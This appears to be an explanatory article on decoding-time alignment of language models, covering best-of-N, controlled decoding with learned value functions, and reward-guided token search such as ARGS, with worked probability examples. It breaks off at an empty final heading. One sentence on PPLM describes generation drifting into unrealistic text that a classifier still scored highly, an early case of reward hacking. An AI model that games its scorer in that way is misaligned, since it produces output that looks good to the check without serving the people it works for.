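# Decoding-time alignment of language models as an alternative to fine-tuning

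## How a language model generates text, and what alignment changes

Decoding-time alignment methods steer a language model's output toward a preference or a rule while the model generates text, without changing its weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. Many papers call the same approach inference-time alignment or test-time alignment. The standard alternative is fine-tuning, a further round of training that changes the weights until the model produces the preferred kind of response unaided.

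*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to avoid fine-tuning: it can overwrite knowledge the model gained earlier, it takes a great deal of data and computing power, and the owners of closed models such as GPT-4 do not give outsiders access to the weights. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the goal may differ between users or change over time, and a model trained for a single goal is poorly suited to this.

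### Tokens, logits and decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. A prompt together with the part of the response written so far makes up a prefix. For any prefix the model computes one number per vocabulary entry, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits s into probabilities for the next token v:

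p(v | prefix) = exp(s_v) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to the last logit changes the probabilities to about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. In general, adding a to a logit multiplies that token's probability by exp(a), and then all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Many decoding-time methods work by choosing what to add to the logits.

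The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its next-token probabilities. The symbol π_ref(y | x) denotes this probability under the frozen model to be steered, usually called the base model or reference model. "Base" here means only that the model's weights stay fixed. It may be a model straight from training on web text, or one that has already learned to follow instructions.

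A decoding procedure turns the model's probabilities into text. It picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until an end marker or a length limit stops the loop. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. This only approximates the most probable response, because a likely first word can lead into unlikely sentences. Beam search gives a better approximation by carrying several prefixes forward at once. However, the most probable response is not always a good one. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) report in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of decoding methods, that exact search for the most probable output of translation models often returned an empty string, and that greedy decoding can get stuck repeating itself. They explain this with a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The single most likely sequence of 100 flips is all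 heads, which is nothing like a typical sequence.

Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability. This makes the text more varied, but occasionally a very improbable token makes a sentence incoherent. Practitioners therefore trim or reshape the distribution before drawing from it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9. A temperature setting divides every logit by a constant, and values near zero approach greedy decoding. These methods change the output without changing the model's weights, but they use no information about which responses people prefer.

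### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a raw model's output with that of a model that has had further training. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the raw model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush and then continues with other politicians, executive orders and stray calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models produce the fact, but they differ in which continuations of the prompt are likely.

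The usual way to get from the first behaviour to the second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train the model on example questions and answers, train a reward model on human judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher reward. The reward model, written r(x, y), is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

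Its training data are comparisons. Labelers look at two responses to the same prompt and mark one as better, y_w, and the other as worse, y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, ties the scores to the choices:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Training minimizes the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the dataset. When the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that y_w is the preferred response is one half, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order affect training most.

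This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt would change none of the predictions, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out. The comparisons are also between finished responses, and *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that they do not determine the score of a partial response.

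### The target: a tilted version of the base model

Raising the reward as far as it will go would be a mistake, since the reward model is a stand-in for human judgment and is accurate only on text resembling its training data. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away from the base model. The measure of movement is the KL divergence. For a policy π, meaning any distribution over responses, it is

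KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where E_{y∼π} stands for the average over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π favours responses that were improbable under the base model. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The objective is then to choose the policy π that maximizes

E_{y∼π} [ r(x, y) ] − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

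The steering strength is λ, and a larger λ means a smaller penalty for departing from the base model. (Many papers write β for 1/λ.) RLHF uses this objective, and Entesari and colleagues describe it as canonical for test-time alignment too. The two approaches therefore largely share a goal but differ in how they pursue it.

The problem has an exact solution. Multiply the objective by λ, which does not change where its maximum lies, and gather both terms into one average:

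E_{y∼π} [ λ r(x, y) − log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Now define a new distribution, along with the constant Z(x) that makes it sum to one:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(λ r(x, y))

Taking the logarithm of the definition gives λ r(x, y) = log( π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + log Z(x). Put that into the average, and the π_ref terms cancel to leave

log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_λ)

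The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is the tilted policy π_λ.

For example, suppose the base model gives a dull response with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The tilt leaves the good response's probability unchanged at λ = 0, and raises it to 0.23 at λ = 1 and 0.69 at λ = 3. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero however high its reward, because the formula only multiplies the base model's probabilities.

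The formula gives no practical way to draw a sample, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^86 possible responses of exactly 20 tokens, about one sentence, and the reward must be computed for each one.

Fine-tuning avoids computing the sum by training a network to imitate the tilted policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm of classic RLHF, repeatedly samples responses from the current model, scores them, and shifts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each score is the response's reward minus (1/λ) log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), where π_θ is the model under training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. They solve the tilted-policy formula for the reward to get r(x, y) = (1/λ) log( π_λ(y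 | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + (1/λ) log Z(x), and substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel, leaving an ordinary loss on the language model's own probabilities for preferred and rejected responses. Both methods do the extra computation once, during training, and the trained model then generates text by plain sampling.

### Keeping the weights and changing the choice

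A decoding-time method leaves π_ref unchanged and alters the procedure that turns its probabilities into text. The simplest example, best-of-N, draws N complete responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score.

How far does that move the output from the base model? Rank all possible responses by reward and let u, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of base-model draws that a response outscores. For a single draw u is uniform. For the best of N draws its density is N u^(N−1), and the average logarithm of that density under the best-of-N policy is

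log N − (N − 1)/N

This is about 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 2.93 for N = 50. Going from 16 samples to 50 roughly triples the computation and adds 1.1 nats.

For years papers quoted this expression as the exact KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, even if best-of-N always returns the good output, but the formula keeps growing with N. The argument with u treats responses as a continuum and so ignores the chance of drawing the same response twice. The bound is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one, which is often true for long free-form answers but not for yes-or-no answers. Beirami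 and colleagues also show that best-of-N outscores a fresh draw from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80 per cent for N = 4.

Best-of-N can return only responses that the base model generated. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats this as a basic limitation of every method that samples candidates. Best-of-N also adds delay, because it must generate all N responses in full before comparing them.

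Token-level methods intervene earlier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives their common form. Each candidate token v gets the score

log π_ref(v | prefix) + λ s(prefix, v)

where s is some auxiliary rating of the prefix with v appended, and the decoder applies softmax to the results. The probability of v is then proportional to π_ref(v | prefix) exp(λ s(prefix, v)), which looks like the tilted policy on the scale of one token. Rashid and colleagues note the practical gain: the normalizing sum now runs over the vocabulary, so a computer can do it at every step. They also note the catch. For an arbitrary s, nothing guarantees that a string of such choices amounts to a draw from the tilted policy over whole responses. The methods differ mainly in where s comes from.

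One natural candidate is the value function, the average reward that a prefix leads to if the base model writes the rest. Calling the prompt x, the partial response y_≤t and the remainder z,

V(x, y_≤t) = E_{z∼π_ref( · | x, y_≤t)} [ r(x, y_≤t z) ]

If three quarters of the base model's completions of a prefix receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the value of that prefix is 0.75. Averaging the rewards of new completions for every candidate token would be very slow, so in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a network called a prefix scorer to predict the value directly.

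### Origins in controlled generation

Most of these ideas were developed before people described them as alignment. From about 2019, researchers working on controlled generation wanted to produce text with a given attribute a, such as a topic, a positive tone or an absence of abuse. Welleck and colleagues write the goal as sampling in proportion to π_ref(y | x) p(a | x, y)^λ, where p(a | x, y) is a classifier's probability that the text has the attribute. This is a tilted policy whose reward is log p(a | x, y), and at λ = 1 it is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for y given x and a.

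*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used gradients from a classifier to steer a frozen GPT-2. Before each token, the method took three to ten small steps that changed the model's stored internal activations to raise the classifier's probability for the desired attribute. The classifier could be as simple as a list of topic words, and setting the steering strength to zero recovered the original model. Optimizing for the classifier alone soon produced unrealistic text that the classifier still scored highly, an early case of what later work calls reward hacking, so the method added a KL term to keep the output close to GPT-2's own.

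PPLM's gradient steps were slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with a small language model trained on text labelled by attribute. For each new token, GeDi runs this model twice, once conditioned on the wanted attribute and once on its opposite, then uses Bayes' rule to classify every possible next token at once. GPT2-XL took 0.060 seconds per token unsteered, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM.

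Both methods evaluate the text so far, whereas *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have the attribute, and multiplied the next-token probabilities by its output. Yang and Klein made the training examples by cutting labelled texts at every position and giving each prefix the label of the full text. The hardest test was to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44 per cent of the time, a fine-tuned model 21 per cent, and PPLM and the unsteered model never. The classifier's prediction resembles a value function whose reward is having the attribute, and Mudgal and colleagues build directly on FUDGE.

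Lookahead search anticipates later text without a trained predictor. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) extends each candidate by a few tokens and checks how likely the continuations are to meet a requirement. In the paper's example, the text must contain the word "snow". The base model rates "summer" as a more likely next word than "winter", but the search picks "winter" because its continuations are more likely to lead to "snow". On a task of writing sentences from given words, human raters scored off-the-shelf GPT-2 with this search slightly above fine-tuned versions, at 2.70 against 2.60 on a three-point scale.

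*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steers a base model with two small fine-tuned models instead of a classifier. One is fine-tuned on acceptable comments and the other on toxic ones, and a multiple of the difference between their logits is added to the base model's logits. On 10,000 harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52 per cent to 13 per cent with DExperts and to 22 per cent with GeDi, according to an automatic classifier. GeDi also lost more fluency. When human raters compared single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. The same small models also steered a version of GPT-3 through its public interface, which exposed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

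### Four views of what should do the steering

Controlled-generation methods became alignment methods when researchers replaced topic and toxicity classifiers with learned reward models, but the methods kept their differences. One group of researchers holds that a learned value function should guide decoding. They argue that a decoder needs a forecast of the finished response's reward to choose the next token, and that this forecast should come from a network trained to make it. The prefix scorers of Mudgal and colleagues, which build on FUDGE, take this approach.

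Other methods use existing reward models. ARGS applies one to partial text at each token, while DeAL treats generation as a search in which the reward model ranks candidate paths. This approach is attractive because users can switch to a new reward model without training a new scorer for it.

Methods that build on DExperts take the signal that guides decoding from a second language model, or from the difference between a tuned model and an untuned one. A language model scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass and is designed to work on prefixes, so the difficulty of scoring unfinished text with a reward model does not arise in the same form.

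According to the last view, a reward fixed in advance is the wrong thing to optimize, however well the decoder does it, if users want different things or change what they want during a conversation. Its proponents want the objective to remain adjustable during generation, either by letting users set the weights on several goals or by using their reactions as the signal.

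## Steering with a learned value function

A decoder must choose each token before the rest of the response exists. Researchers who steer with a learned value function argue that the only useful score at that point is a prediction of how good the finished response will be, and that the quality of the text so far matters only as evidence for that prediction.

In two of FUDGE's outputs, an earlier word makes it easier for later words to meet the goal. One line of verse had to end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" was already a reasonable next word, and a check for an immediate rhyme would have favoured it. FUDGE produced "pretty" first, which moved "clear" to the tenth syllable. When Yang and Klein steered toward the topic of space, the output mentioned a "mysterious ship". Their list of space words did not include "ship", but the phrase leads easily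 to "Earth", which was on the list.

A reward model trained on finished responses does not supply such forecasts, and adding unfinished examples to its training data would not be enough. The opening "I understand why you are asking" can lead to a full answer or a refusal. Its expected reward is an average over those endings, weighted by how often each occurs, and the weights depend on which model writes the rest. The value therefore differs between a model that goes on to refuse nine times in ten and one that refuses once in ten. The text of the prefix does not contain these frequencies, so a scorer has to learn them from the base model's behaviour. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a study of methods that use extra computation during generation, make the general point that a learned evaluator is a proxy whose validity depends on its supervision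 and on how a system uses it.

For a yes-or-no attribute a, Bayes' rule gives the forecast an exact role:

p(v | prefix, a) ∝ π_ref(v | prefix) p(a | prefix, v)

FUDGE's classifier estimates the second factor. If the classifier were perfect, FUDGE would sample exactly from the base model's distribution over texts that have the attribute. Yang and Klein say that FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute because the classifier makes errors and because they apply it only to the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

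### The tokenwise objective

Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al.) extends this idea from attributes to numerical rewards. A response receives a reward of zero until the end marker appears, and then it receives r(x, y), so the method relies on the value function V.

At each prefix, the decoder needs a distribution π over the next token. Its benefit is the advantage, which is the expected gain in value over the base model's own choice:

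A(π) = Σ_v π(v | prefix) V(prefix, v) − V(prefix)

The base model's advantage is zero, because the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later. The cost of π is its KL divergence D(π) from the base model's next-token distribution. Mudgal and colleagues maximize

J(π) = λ A(π) − D(π)

Their Theorem 2.1 states that the maximum is unique and has the form

π\*(v | prefix) = π_ref(v | prefix) exp(λ V(prefix, v)) / Z(prefix)

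The proof repeats the derivation of the tilted policy on the scale of one token, and arrives at

J(π) = log Z(prefix) − λ V(prefix) − KL(π ‖ π\*)

As before, only the last term depends on π. The result applies to one choice at a time, and Mudgal and colleagues note that this formulation is more restrictive than RLHF's whole-response objective.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the base model has three candidate first tokens. "Yes" tends to lead to a careless answer and "Usually" to a mixed one. "That" tends to lead to "That depends on the dose", which the reward model scores highly.

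| Next token | Base probability | Value | Steered, λ = 1 | Steered, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Usually | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| That | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

At λ = 5, the product for "That" is 0.10 × exp(4.5) = 9.00. The products for the other two tokens are 1.63 and 3.65, so the sum is 14.29 and "That" gets a probability of 9.00 / 14.29 = 0.63. The expected value rises from 0.36 under the base model to 0.42 at λ = 1 and 0.72 at λ = 5. The KL divergence at this one token position is 0.03 nats at λ = 1 and 0.93 nats at λ = 5.

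If the scorer rated all three tokens 0.3 too high, the steered probabilities would not change, because the common factor cancels in the division. Steering therefore depends on accurate score differences between candidates that differ only in their last token. Those differences can be small, and errors in them matter more as λ grows.

### Two ways to train the prefix scorer

The ideal training loss would be the squared difference between the scorer's output V_θ and the true value V, summed over all prefixes. Nobody can compute V directly, so Mudgal and colleagues propose two substitutes.

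CD-FUDGE applies FUDGE's training rule to rewards. The base model writes a complete response, the reward model scores it, and every prefix of that response gets the final score as its target:

½ Σ_t ( V_θ(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y) )²

This target usually differs from the prefix's true value. For example, a prefix whose completions earn either 1 or 0 never receives a target of 0.75, even if that is its value. But the errors cancel on average. For a fixed prefix, the expected squared error equals (V_θ − V)² plus the variance of the final reward. The variance does not depend on the scorer's weights, so the average gradient is the same as for the ideal loss.

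This argument requires the base model to write the training responses, because a scorer trained on texts from another source learns how those texts tend to end. Mudgal and colleagues also prove that training converges to the best scorer, but their proof assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, a condition on the shape of the loss that may not hold for a large neural network.

CD-Q, the second method, uses the fact that a prefix's value is the average of the values one token later. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a Bellman identity. The target for an unfinished prefix is

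Σ_v π_ref(v | prefix) V_θ(prefix, v)

and the target for a finished response is its reward. In the example about medicines, the target for the prompt is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. CD-FUDGE would instead use the reward of whichever single response the base model happened to write.

The Bellman target averages over every possible next token, which removes some of the sampling noise. It also lets developers train on existing responses from any source, provided they can query the base model for its next-token probabilities. But the targets depend on the scorer's own estimates, so early in training they are accurate only at the end of a response, and accuracy has to spread backward from there.

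### From tokens to blocks

In tokenwise decoding, the decoder adds λV_θ to the base model's logits at every step and samples from the result. Mudgal and colleagues also introduced blockwise decoding, which samples K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, without changing its logits, and keeps the one with the highest prefix score. This repeats until the selected block contains the end marker.

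If M is as long as the whole response, this procedure becomes best-of-N with the prefix scorer in place of the reward model. With shorter blocks, the system can start displaying text after M tokens, which avoids the delay of best-of-N. Selection also compounds from block to block. Choosing the best of six blocks at four successive points requires sampling only 24 blocks, but if each block added to the reward independently, the result would equal the best of 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

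Compounding also moves the output further from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues' upper bound on the KL divergence is the best-of-N expression, log K − (K − 1)/K, multiplied by the number of blocks. For K = 6 and four blocks, the bound is 3.8 nats, compared with 0.96 nats for a single choice among six complete responses.

### How well Controlled Decoding works

The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model, as the base model and as the starting point for the scorers. The first reward was the length of a reply in a Reddit conversation. Length has little practical value as a goal, but a program can measure it without error, so any failure must come from the steering. Blockwise decoding with CD-Q and K = 6 roughly matched best-of-N with 50 samples in both reply length and KL divergence. Tokenwise steering also lengthened the replies, and it drifted less from the base model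 than the fine-tuned models did.

Blockwise decoding with CD-FUDGE did much worse. To find out why, Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the length of finished replies. CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, and the researchers suspect this noise explains its poor performance. The proof that CD-FUDGE's gradient is correct on average does not bound this noise.

A harder test used a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The larger PaLM 2-L judged the results. Tokenwise steering improved results little here. Blockwise decoding substantially raised the win rate against the base model with either scorer, but neither matched best-of-N. Blockwise CD-Q also fell short of best-of-N on summaries of Reddit posts.

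The scorers' accuracy helps explain these results. On 1,500 test pairs of finished responses, the reward model matched the human choice 70.9 per cent of the time, CD-Q 63.1 per cent and CD-FUDGE 62.9 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the prefix scorers' margin over chance was more than a third smaller than the reward model's. Finished responses should be the easiest case, since nothing remains to forecast. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data, and call good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient for a reliable prefix scorer.

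The results for block size support the same conclusion. Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, and the best results came from M = 32, the largest size tested. Mudgal and colleagues did not try longer blocks because the savings over best-of-N would disappear. Larger blocks probably worked better because two blocks of 32 tokens usually differ in value by more than two single tokens do, so the same scoring error reverses fewer choices. These results fit poorly with the strict form of the view, in which the scorer guides every token. The theorem covers that form, but on helpfulness and harmlessness the scorer was more useful when it made fewer choices between longer pieces of text.

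Mudgal and colleagues also used the CD-Q scorers with new base models, without retraining the scorers. They replaced PaLM 2-XXS with PaLM 2-S in the length experiment and with PaLM 2-XS in the HH experiment. Performance was on a par with best-of-N in both cases. Such transfer is not guaranteed, because a prefix's value depends on how the base model completes it, and another model may complete it differently. However, all three models belong to one family, so their completions may be more alike than those of unrelated models.

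### Better targets for the value function

At about the same time, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. Their method addresses a weakness of PPO, which trains a value network alongside the language model. Each update to the language model changes what the value network must predict, and errors in the value network then distort the next update. Their method keeps the language model frozen, so the value network has a fixed target.

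Han and colleagues train it with TD(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning method that blends the two kinds of target in Controlled Decoding. Write μ for the method's own parameter, which has nothing to do with steering strength. In its standard form, the target G_t for the prefix of t tokens is

G_t = (1 − μ) V_θ(x, y_≤t+1) + μ G_{t+1}

and the target for the finished response is its reward. At μ = 1 every prefix gets the final reward, as in CD-FUDGE. At μ = 0 each prefix gets the network's estimate for the prefix one token longer, which resembles CD-Q except that it follows only the token that the base model actually drew. Han and colleagues mostly used μ = 0.95. The target then rests on estimates about 20 tokens ahead on average, and a prefix 100 tokens from the end gives the final reward a direct weight of less than 1 per cent.

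They also compared ways for the network to output its estimates. One design reads the prefix once and returns a value for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It is fast, but the output weights for tokens that are rare in the training data barely change during training and can produce arbitrary values. Ignoring all but the most probable tokens helped a great deal, as did splitting the output into a value for the prefix and a correction for each token. No version of this design performed as well as a network that reads the prefix with the candidate token appended and returns one number.

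A value function that outputs a single number must be evaluated separately for each candidate token. Value Augmented Sampling therefore scores only the k tokens most probable under the base model (k = 20 in the summarization experiments) and gives every other token the average of those k values. This leaves an unscored token's probability unchanged relative to that of a candidate with the average value.

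With 7-billion-parameter Llama models as the base, GPT-4 preferred Value Augmented Sampling's summaries to FUDGE's in 59.7 per cent of comparisons. Against best-of-N with 128 samples, the figure was 49.1 per cent, close to a tie, but Value Augmented Sampling needed at most a sixth of the computation. When a 1-billion-parameter scorer guided a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the steered responses beat the unsteered model's 68 per cent of the time, though larger scorers did better.

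The method needs only the base model's output probabilities, so Han and colleagues could apply it to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. The task was to write correct calls to a home-search tool, and the reward was success or failure. A 1-billion-parameter scorer, trained on GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 queries, reranked the five most probable tokens at each step. This raised the success rate from 17.4 to 27.9 per cent without an example in the prompt, and from 62.8 to 84.5 per cent with one.

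Han and colleagues also tested whether more accurate forecasts improve steering. They estimated the true value of each partial answer by averaging the rewards of ten completions, and trained scorers on increasing amounts of data. With 32,000 examples, the scorer's mean squared error was 0.852 and the steered model's reward was 0.287. With 96,000 examples, the error fell to 0.676 and the reward rose to 0.411. This is good evidence that forecast accuracy limits the method, although the reward comes from the same reward model that supplied the training targets.

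Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, object to giving every prefix of a response the same target. They report that scorers trained this way tend to assign nearly the same value to every token, especially after the first few positions. Such a scorer gives the decoder almost nothing to choose by. They ask only that the average of the predictions match the reward:

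( (1/T) Σ_t V_θ(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y) )²

where T is the number of tokens. The predictions for individual prefixes can then rise and fall along the response.

The objection is weaker in theory than it looks, because the shared target is correct on average when the base model writes the training responses. Hu and colleagues used existing datasets instead, so that guarantee did not apply. Their own loss also doesn't force each prediction to equal the expected final reward. For a response with two prefixes and a reward of 1, the predictions (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0) all have zero loss.

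The new loss nevertheless worked better. Hu and colleagues steered every token of Qwen3-1.7B and scored the output with a separate reward model. On 100 harmful requests, the average score was −6.47 for the base model, 12.99 with the shared target and 16.25 with the averaged target. On 100 ordinary instructions, the scores were 1.81, 3.13 and 5.53. ARGS, which applies a reward model to the partial text, scored −3.51 on the harmful requests and −9.57 on the ordinary ones. The comparison with ARGS somewhat favours the value functions, since they were trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model while ARGS used a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

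Hu and colleagues also found that the decoder should leave many tokens unsteered. Their method consults the value function only where the base model's next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning that several continuations are plausible. Steering between 20 and 80 per cent of tokens gave the best balance of reward and computation. Constant steering can do damage, probably because the tilting formula lets a scorer's error outweigh the base model's near-certainty. Suppose the base model gives 0.99 to the token that correctly finishes a word and 0.01 to a wrong one, and the scorer mistakenly rates the wrong token 0.7 higher. At λ = 5, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.25.

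### Refitting the value function on steered text

Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling both estimate the expected reward if the base model writes the rest of the response, but during steered generation the steered model writes it. Suppose that under the base model, one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.6, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. The first has the higher value, 0.6 versus 0.5, but the second is the better choice if the decoder can later recognize and avoid the branch that leads to 0.

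Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, argue that this mismatch also leaves the value function inaccurate where it matters most. Its training data come from the base model, so they contain few examples of the high-reward text toward which the decoder is steering. Their remedy, iterative value refinement, alternates between generating text and fitting the value function:

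1. The base model writes four responses to each training prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A value function learns to predict the final reward from every prefix, using the same regression as CD-FUDGE.
3. The value function steers the base model at λ = 2, and the steered model writes new responses to the prompts.
4. The value function trains again on the new responses and their rewards.

Liu and colleagues stop after two rounds of fitting. They argue informally that the procedure narrows the gap, because several samples per prompt cover more of the possible responses and steered samples lie closer to those an optimal policy would produce. Theorem 2.1 does not apply directly to the refitted function, because the theorem uses values under the base model.

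Most comparisons used a form of blockwise decoding that keeps several partial responses at once. The base model samples B new blocks to extend each of B partial responses, and the decoder keeps the B highest-scoring of the B² results. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward was 3.2 for the base model, 4.05 for FUDGE, 4.15 for Value Augmented Sampling and 4.3 for iterative refinement. One round of fitting with four samples per prompt reached 4.25, so the second round added almost nothing.

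It helped more in dialogue. FUDGE and Value Augmented Sampling both scored about 2.7, while the new method scored 2.8 after one round, 3.1 after two and only 3.15 after three. According to GPT-4, the responses after two rounds beat the base model's 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for Value Augmented Sampling and 64.9 per cent for FUDGE.

Liu and colleagues estimate that iterative refinement used eight times as much training computation as either competing method, so these comparisons do not control for computation. But more data alone probably does not explain the second round's gain in dialogue, because adding a fifth base-model sample per prompt improved results only slightly.

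Varying the steering strength in the summarization task gives stronger evidence for the mismatch. The rewards of FUDGE, Value Augmented Sampling and ARGS began to fall once the steered text's token-level KL divergence from the base model passed 0.4. Iterative refinement still reached a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, where the others stayed below 3.2. This is expected if the older value functions are least accurate on text that the base model rarely generates.

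An experiment with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers also suggests that varied training data help. Liu and colleagues trained one value function on the responses of a safety-trained Llama 3 model and another on those of an "uncensored" version. The uncensored model gave safe responses 65.3 per cent of the time without steering, 81.0 per cent with the value function trained on the safety-trained model's responses, and 86.2 per cent with the one trained on its own responses. They suggest that the uncensored model's responses are more varied, but leave testing this to future work.

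Their value functions transferred between model sizes, as the scorers in Controlled Decoding had. One fitted to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised that model's reward on an instruction-following task by 11.8 points, a 1-billion-parameter model's by 11.5, and an 8-billion-parameter model's by 12.8.

Liu and colleagues also found that applying the value function at every second or fourth token often gave rewards as good as or better than applying it at every token. Steering every token took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long as steering every fourth. They acknowledge that, even with refitting, the method cannot produce good responses that lie entirely outside the base model's usual range.

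## Searching with an existing reward model

A value function must be trained separately and may need retraining when the reward or the base model changes. Researchers who treat decoding as a search consider much of this work unnecessary because a suitable scorer often already exists. RLHF produces a reward model, developers publish others that anyone can download, and a few lines of code can check a rule such as a word limit without error. If the decoder uses such a scorer directly, changing the objective only requires replacing the scorer.

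Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) also worry in *DeAL* that one fine-tuned model cannot suit users who disagree about principles. They add that some users cannot disclose their objective to the developer, for instance because they trained a reward model on confidential data. Decoding-time search lets these users apply the objective themselves, as long as they can see the base model's next-token probabilities.

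In the best-known experiments, the researchers trained their own reward models on public comparison data. These models were "existing" only in the sense that the researchers did not then train a scorer for unfinished text.

### ARGS: scoring each candidate token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use the simplest form of the idea. The name stands for "alignment as reward-guided search", and the method builds a response one token at a time:

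1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities, and the decoder keeps the k most probable tokens.
2. The decoder appends each of these candidates to the prefix, and the reward model scores the k resulting texts.
3. Each candidate v receives the score log π_ref(v | prefix) + λ r(prefix, v).
4. ARGS-greedy takes the candidate with the highest score. ARGS-stochastic divides the scores by a temperature, applies softmax and draws at random.
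5. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the loop repeats up to a set length.

Khanov and colleagues use the same formula as Controlled Decoding, but replace the forecast V with the reward model's score of the text so far. They write w for λ. Critics of the method doubt that these scores mean anything, since the reward model was trained only on finished responses.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants help with job interviews and has already said that any kind of work will do. Greedy decoding produced the reply "What kind of work would you like to do?" The ARGS response began with "Have you tried preparing for the interview?" and then gave advice. Suppose the base model had given "What" a probability of 0.5 and "Have" 0.2, and the reward model had scored the two prefixes 1.0 and 1.8. At λ = 1.5, "What" scores −0.69 + 1.5 = 0.81 and "Have" scores −1.61 + 2.7 = 1.09, so ARGS-greedy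 picks "Have". With these probabilities, the reward gap must exceed log(0.5/0.2)/1.5, or about 0.61, for ARGS-greedy to pick "Have".

At a temperature of 1, the method samples from π_ref exp(λr), restricted to the k candidates. Khanov and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens both terms and raises the effective steering strength from 1.5 to about 2.1. In the example, "Have" would then be one and a half times as likely as "What".

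### What the ARGS results show

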